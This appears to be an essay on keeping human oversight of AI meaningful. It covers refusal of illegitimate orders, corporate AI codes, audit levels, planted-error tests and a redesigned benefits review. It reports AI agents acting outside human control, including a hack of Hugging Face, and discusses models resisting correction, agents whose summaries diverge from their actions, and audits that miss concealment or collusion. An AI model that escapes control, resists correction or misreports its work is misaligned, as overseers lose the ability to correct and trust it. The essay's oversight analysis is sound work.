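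Even an ordinary government scheme can be a hard case for an AI system designed to follow the law. Suppose the Australian government had told an AI system to send the Robodebt letters in 2016, when government lawyers had already questioned the method but ministers were treating it as lawful. A system that accepted the department's legal position would have sent them. Refusing would have been right, but few people would want software to stop a public service whenever lawyers disagree about whether it is legal.

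Mistaken refusals could also be common. Suppose AI systems carry out a million government orders a year, and ten of those orders are part of an illegitimate seizure of power. If the systems catch all ten but wrongly refuse one legitimate order in every thousand, they refuse about 1,010 orders, of which 1,000 are legitimate. Officials would need a quick way to overrule refusals and would soon use it out of habit, and a plotter could use it too.

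Someone also has to decide what counts as an illegitimate seizure of power. Sibarium's hostile article questions the values of the people behind the constitution. One of them, Anthropic employee Joe Carlsmith, discusses how to write such documents in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), speaking for himself. Whatever their values, Anthropic's staff are writing this definition for the kind of company whose leaders Forethought thinks need watching. Anthropic can also revise the constitution, as it revised its safety policy.

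Microsoft prioritizes human control of AI. Under the draft code of conduct it published in September 2026, its models would never resist correction or shutdown and would treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the need for control urgent after roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. His side has more evidence because AI agents have already acted outside human control, whereas nobody has yet used an obedient AI workforce to take over a country.

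An obedient AI system is only as safe as the person giving it orders. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* that the code would keep models under the control of authorised people or systems. A leader who took over a company or ministry that controls such models would become one of those authorised people, or could appoint them. The rule that protects the public from a rogue AI system would then help the leader correct any system that failed to obey.

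The two approaches overlap. Microsoft's code would also have its models refuse some requests, with red lines that users and operators couldn't override. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and malicious deepfakes among them. These red lines would block some of the help a violent coup might need, but would do less to stop a leader who ordered AI to take over the work of independent election officials, which involves no weapon or cyberattack. Anthropic also trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, so it wants a model that can refuse an order without resisting correction.

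A model that refuses to act but lets people switch it off seems safer than one that only obeys or one that resists. It can't hold on to power itself, and a leader can't simply order it to help. But anyone who is allowed to correct the model can retrain it until it complies. If the leader can order the retraining alone, the model's refusal will only delay him. Requiring several people to agree makes him depend on human cooperation again.

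### Policy that assumes a trustworthy executive

Asterisk warns that AI policy in the United States usually relies on the executive branch for technical expertise, implementation and oversight. The three bills before Congress fit this pattern, since each would place its new regulator in the Commerce Department. The power to block a model could help prevent a disaster, but a dishonest administration could use it against a company that refused to remove limits on surveillance, and could approve a more obedient competitor. Forethought's recommendations share some of this weakness, because they rely on governments to impose safeguards on AI developers, and Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to stage a coup. It does recommend building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

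Policies can fail without any bad intent. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in its first week. Asterisk uses the engineering term "graceful degradation" for the alternative, in which a system keeps working after one part fails, as an aircraft can still land when an engine stops.

One of its examples is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would protect workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court, so officials couldn't block the complaint by doing nothing. They could still reject it quickly for poor reasons, as Asterisk acknowledges, but they would have to do so on the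 record. A developer may also release a new model long before the 180 days are over, so the bill would protect the worker sooner than it would stop the danger.

Asterisk also proposes that Congress have its own technical experts, as it did from 1972 until it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Legislators could then check what companies and the administration told them about a model. A more ambitious proposal would provide experts to state attorneys general, regulators and courts through a legally protected network based at the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is an odd place for a safeguard against the executive because the president appoints its members, so much would depend on how well the law protected the network's staff and budget.

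Spreading authority in this way would also make it harder for a good administration to act quickly, and some states would write bad rules. Asterisk accepts these drawbacks while AI is still spreading and its risks are uncertain. The choice is harder when a danger could become a catastrophe within days, because waiting for several independent bodies to agree might then be worse than trusting one.

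## Design principles and the evidence for them

Philosophers, regulators and AI researchers have proposed many ways to keep human oversight from becoming a formality, but they have tested few of these on AI systems in everyday use. Much of the evidence therefore comes from aviation, nuclear weapons and financial audit, where people have supervised dangerous or secretive activities for much longer.

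### What control is supposed to achieve

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that a system responds to the human reasons that matter in a situation, and would behave differently if those reasons or the facts changed. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. The benefits system makes a similar mistake when it treats the cleaner's back pay as regular income. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings, for instance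 by adding separate lanes that keep driverless cars away from cyclists.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. The clerk doesn't meet it either if she signs without knowing how the system treats back pay.

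Meeting these conditions is little indication that the outcome is good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. Kozlovski (2025) adds in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the relevant reasons may not favour a single action. If two job applicants have different strengths and neither is clearly better, tracking can't determine whom the system should recommend.

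Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the overseers' weaknesses. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through fixed terms of office and independent courts, for example. Laux derives six principles for AI:

- Organisations justify the system and its oversight, preferably with tests of how well the overseers perform.
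- Auditors serve limited terms.
- Groups make important decisions.
- No overseeing institution holds too much power.
- People can challenge decisions and hold overseers to account.
- The public can see how the oversight works and whether the human role is real.

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors weakens their ties to a developer, but also removes people who have just learned how its systems work. Laux offers a framework for local designs but has not tested it. Distrust in this sense need not be an insult, since people can trust and distrust the same party in different respects, as *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* notes. An office may trust a clerk's honesty and still check her work for careless mistakes.

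### Tests with planted errors

Reviewers can stop noticing errors without anyone finding out, because nobody knows which of the system's real decisions were wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's output. An employer could respond to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or more training. The EDPS describes similar software already used in airports, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them.

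Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it, because they make errors less rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The improvement may fade quickly, as it seemed to among the programmers who had just seen a coding agent fail.

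Measuring a reviewer's catch rate usefully requires a fair number of planted test cases. If she catches 60 out of 100, her true rate probably lies between about 50 and 70 per cent, but if she catches 6 out of 10, it could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

The method takes reviewers' time, and somebody has to remove each planted error before it does harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance. Reviewers may then learn to recognise the fakes, and managers who want good scores may plant easy ones. Airport screening is an easier case than most AI oversight, because everyone agrees that a gun in a bag is a threat, whereas only someone who knows benefits law well can write a convincing wrong refusal. The results are also useless if nobody acts on them.

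### Fewer approvals, with independent information

Approval fatigue sets in when a system asks a person to approve everything. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting an AI agent take specified minor actions alone, using software to check whatever needs no judgement, and having a person review the rest. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. At important moments, the interface could prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind the approval. Trials of a related idea, asking reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, have had mixed results.

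The reviewer also needs evidence that the system didn't write. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions, because the two can differ. A 2021 experiment described by the EDPS shows the danger of relying on the system's own account. In the experiment, 220 clinicians read written cases of depression and chose treatments. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

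The evidence for requesting fewer approvals is more indirect. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected plans far more often than individual commands, and Allegheny County's screeners caught many wrong scores when they had the family's records. Neither case isolates the effect of asking less often. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike designs that make them think harder, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to avoid such designs.

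Giving a reviewer fewer cases and more time for each helps only if the selected cases include enough of the errors. Suppose the clerk has five hours a day, enough to spend ninety seconds on each of 200 decisions or ten minutes on each of the 30 most doubtful. She catches 40 per cent of the wrong refusals she sees at the faster pace and 90 per cent at the slower one. If the 30 doubtful cases include 80 per cent of all wrong refusals, the slower review catches 72 per cent of the total. If they include only 40 per cent, it catches 36 per cent, slightly fewer than she would catch by reviewing all 200 quickly.

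The EDPS recommends checking a sample of the remaining decisions, with more checks where the risk is high or the system is unsure. Sampling usually finds an error only after it has affected someone, and it doesn't protect people outside the sample. The arrangement becomes nominal if the organisation sets the threshold for "doubtful" based on how many reviewers it wants to pay, or puts so many changes in one batch that nobody reads them.

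### Practice without the AI

A reviewer who no longer does the work herself may forget how to do it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work, or switching staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

Aviation shows how people can struggle to take over when automation fails. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), investigators found that the crew lacked adequate training to handle such a situation without automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without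 a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

If reviewers lose their skills in the same way, they should practise the judgement that the AI normally replaces. A clerk, for example, would need to work out from payslips whether someone qualifies, since filling in the form by hand would teach her little. But the study included only 16 pilots and doesn't show how much practice is enough. Those pilots had also once learned to fly without much automation, so staff who have always used an AI system would need training first.

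Practice without the AI takes time away from real cases, and people may make more mistakes. Using closed cases with known answers keeps those mistakes from affecting real decisions, much as simulators let pilots make errors safely. The exercises are likely to become a formality if managers choose easy cases, ignore the scores or cancel sessions when work piles up.

### Authority to stop without penalty

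The managers in Polish job centres who forbade changes took back a power that the rules granted. Because employers can do this, the EDPS wants operators to be free to intervene without fear of reprisal. Mitchell and colleagues would remove volume targets and reward careful review, because a clerk who loses her bonus when she stops a refusal is still penalised.

Airline pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach, for example one that is too fast or too steep, and fly around for another attempt. Many airlines promise not to punish them for it, but the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety group, found that pilots did so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the landings that went ahead ended safely, which probably taught the crews that it was fine to continue.

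Protection from punishment may therefore be necessary, but it is not enough. It might achieve even less in an office than in aviation, because the clerk does not share the cleaner's risk the way a pilot shares the passengers'. A clear trigger could help, such as a rule that staff must halt refusals of a certain type once they have found three with the same mistake. Staff would then have to justify continuing rather than stopping.

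Giving people the authority to stop an AI system can lead to unnecessary stops, which can also be dangerous in a hospital or a power station. The authority becomes nominal when using it is so unpleasant that nobody does. An outsider can check for this by asking who last stopped the system, how long the stop lasted and what happened to that person's career.

### Safe defaults when nobody responds

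An overseer may be asleep, distracted or too slow. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the investigation the EDPS cites, its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone at the time. A safe default is what a system does when its overseer doesn't respond, such as slowing down when the driver looks away. The EDPS recommends that automated systems recognise when conditions don't allow them to work reliably, then halt or change what they are doing. It also warns against handing control to a person at the last moment, because people are bad at taking over suddenly.

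Railways have long used a dead man's control, which stops the train if the driver releases it. A 2003 accident at Waterfall, near Sydney, shows how it can fail. The driver had a heart attack, and the inquiry found that the weight of his body could have kept the pedal pressed down. The train left the track and seven people died. The device detected pressure on the pedal, which was a poor test of whether the driver was conscious. An hourly prompt asking an AI system's overseer to click "I'm still here" has the same weakness, because a click is poor evidence that the overseer is paying attention.

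A stopped train is usually safe, but many AI systems have no default state that is safe for everyone. If a benefits office refuses claims that nobody reviews in time, an eligible claimant may lose her home. If it pays them, it will pay some people who don't qualify. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse, and engineers can't settle this alone. A system that waits for a person also can't work faster than that person does, and an impatient organisation can defeat the safeguard by treating silence as approval.

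### Separate duties and more than one approver

Mitchell and colleagues would keep oversight away from anyone who benefits from the output, since a reviewer who gains from an approval has a reason to give it. A single insider may also be dishonest or mistaken. For important decisions, the EDPS describes the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must examine a case. The second person can check the first's work, or both can review the case in parallel without knowing each other's answer, which prevents one opinion from influencing the other.

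The benefit depends on how the office combines the answers. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent of wrong refusals and objects to 5 per cent of correct ones:

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals stopped | Correct refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can stop it | 96% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 64% | 0.25% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 89.6% | 0.7% |

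Laux suggests adding a third person to the two who must confirm a biometric match under EU rules. He argues that a second person may guard against bad motives, but two are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgement. Pooling also works best when reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and reviewers who see the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake.

Requiring several people to act together protects better against a bad motive than against an assumption they all share, as the custody of nuclear weapons shows. The American armed forces don't allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, so a traitor needs an accomplice. But in August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours, because several crews had skipped the required checks.

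Requiring a second person's approval should transfer well to rare, deliberate acts such as copying a model's weights or ordering its retraining, where adding a second person costs little. It is less suited to routine decisions made hundreds of times a day, where it can double staff costs and the second person may soon sign whatever the first has signed.

### Auditors that the company neither chooses nor pays

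Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company they audit can replace them, even if their fee doesn't depend on the result. They suggest looking into having auditors paid by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and to wait before moving between an auditing organisation and a company it audits. In other industries, auditors often treat a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees as a threat to their independence. AI auditors would find that limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers.

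The best test of this principle is a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues in 2013. Factories there ordinarily hired their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, repeated some of their measurements and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

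The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Repeating the measurements was probably important, and that is harder to do with AI. An inspector can measure a chimney again with another instrument, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

Financial auditing offers a model for supervising AI auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, a requirement that might be easy to copy.

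Independence is of little use without access. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four assurance levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Access | Approximate cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
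| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of a model's internals, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, or compromised monitoring tools |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

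In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They wanted the leading companies to reach level 2 soon and thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. The scale is useful because a company could otherwise advertise a three-week test as a full investigation.

An audit can also describe its subject accurately but mislead people about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might examine a well-behaved public product but not a riskier internal model, or test settings that the company changes the following week. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusion lapse when the conditions behind it change, and that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

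### Audit from inside the company

Outside auditors see a company only from time to time and may not learn how its staff really work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a permanent internal team that reports to the board and has no part in building or releasing models. The team would examine the models, surrounding systems such as security and monitoring, and how the company makes decisions. Checking only one of these is risky. In 2017, Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software weaknesses that it had not fixed.

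Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff audit work. Employees know the company and can handle its secrets safely, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself impartially. An external firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which an internal chief auditor directs the work and brings in specialists. The British bank Monzo moved from an external firm to a mixed team and then to mostly its own staff as it grew.

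High-risk areas in most industries get an audit about once a year. Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models have appeared roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual audits. They suggest yearly reviews for matters that change slowly, such as the board's procedures, and quicker reviews for models and after incidents. More frequent audits, however, take engineers and safety staff away from other work.

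The case for internal audit rests on professional standards and practice in other fields, and includes no trial at an AI company. Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone won't reassure outsiders because it depends too much on the company. That seems right, but an internal team could still find problems early and keep records that an outside auditor can check later. The team will achieve little if the board won't act on its reports or if management can decide which questions it asks.

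### Protected reporting

Staff often know about failures that auditors miss. For the higher assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for revealing hidden computing work or theft. The EDPS would also let people, including those affected by a decision, report suspected errors and bias anonymously.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of the cases and auditors about 10 per cent. In healthcare, where whistleblowers could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways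 too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Aviation offers a model for handling honest mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator waives some penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI company's staff could use a similar channel to report near misses, such as a safety test that somebody skipped by accident.

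Experts may disagree about whether a lawful AI release is reckless, whereas fraud is illegal and aviation has detailed rules. A channel for reporting AI risks will therefore attract more sincere but mistaken reports, which take time to investigate. Companies are also reasonably concerned about leaks. Such channels usually fail because reports go to the manager responsible or to someone with no power. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned about Robodebt, did reach the head of her department, but the scheme still continued. An outside body should also receive the report, and the organisation should have to respond to it by a deadline.

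### Rules that the bound party can't change alone

A company can abandon its own safety policy when the policy becomes expensive. The remedy is to require someone else's consent, such as a regulator's, a court's or an independent trust's. Laux proposes limits on institutional power and a right to challenge decisions, which serve a similar purpose. A sensible consent rule would let a company tighten its safety policy immediately but loosen it only with consent and after a public waiting period. An AI model that refuses certain orders is a check of this kind only if the person giving the orders can't retrain the model alone.

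Many American nuclear weapons have locks that their custodians can't open without a code from higher authority, so the custodians can't decide for themselves that an exception is justified. But the lock gives little protection if the code is easy to guess. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years so that it wouldn't slow down a launch. The US Air Force has denied this.

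The closest test of outside consent in AI is OpenAI's attempt to end its non-profit's control, which it abandoned after talks with two attorneys general. One case can't establish how reliable such consent is, and charity law gave those officials unusual powers. Requiring consent can also lock in a bad rule, which is a serious problem when the technology changes every few months. Regular review dates reduce that risk. A company may still escape the rule through a generous interpretation or an emergency exception, so the party that must consent should also decide what the rule means.

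### Redesigning the review of benefit claims

The clerk in the benefits office had 90 seconds for each of 200 decisions and a bonus for speed. Her screen showed "income above limit", and she had a button that sent claims back to the same system. If 40 of the 200 decisions are refusals, the office could let the system pay the other 160 claims without her, which would give her seven and a half minutes for each refusal in the same five hours.

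Before the system could propose a refusal, it would have to obtain the claimant's payslips and show which weeks each payment covered. The clerk would see the documents themselves and could phone the claimant or her employer. The clerk's button would pay the claim directly. She could also suspend all refusals that involve back pay, and would have to do so if she found three with the same mistake. The office would scrap the bonus. If nobody reviewed a refusal within ten working days, the claimant would receive provisional support. For large refusals and demands for repayment, a second clerk would judge the case without seeing the first clerk's answer.

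Each day, a specialist outside her team would add one realistic wrong refusal and remove it before a letter went out. After 100 working days, the office would have a reasonable estimate of how many wrong refusals she catches. One morning a month, she would decide old claims without the system's recommendation and then see the correct answers.

By Manheim and Homewood's measure, the old review corrected one wrong refusal in five. If the clerk now catches 75 per cent of wrong refusals and 95 per cent of her corrections take effect, the figure is 1 × 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71. About 71 of every 100 people wrongly refused would then get their money, instead of 20. Those inputs are guesses, but the office could use the planted errors to measure the most important one. It would also make some wrong payments, because nobody reviews the 160 approvals in advance.

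A national audit office, which the benefits agency neither chooses nor pays, would check a random sample of payments and refusals and speak to some of the claimants. Staff could report problems to an ombudsman, and the agency would have to reply within a month. Managers could lengthen the review time freely but would need the audit office's consent to shorten it. A named senior official would have to understand how the system treats irregular income and answer for it publicly, which would satisfy tracing better than the clerk's 40 signatures a day.

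If the office could afford only some of these changes, it should start by giving the clerk the payslips, time to read them and a button that works. Without these, planted errors would measure a failure that the clerk has no means to correct. Even the full design would not protect claimants from an unlawful rule like Robodebt's income averaging, because a careful clerk can apply an unlawful rule correctly. To protect claimants from such a rule, a tribunal that finds it unlawful would need the power to suspend it for every claimant until a higher court decides.
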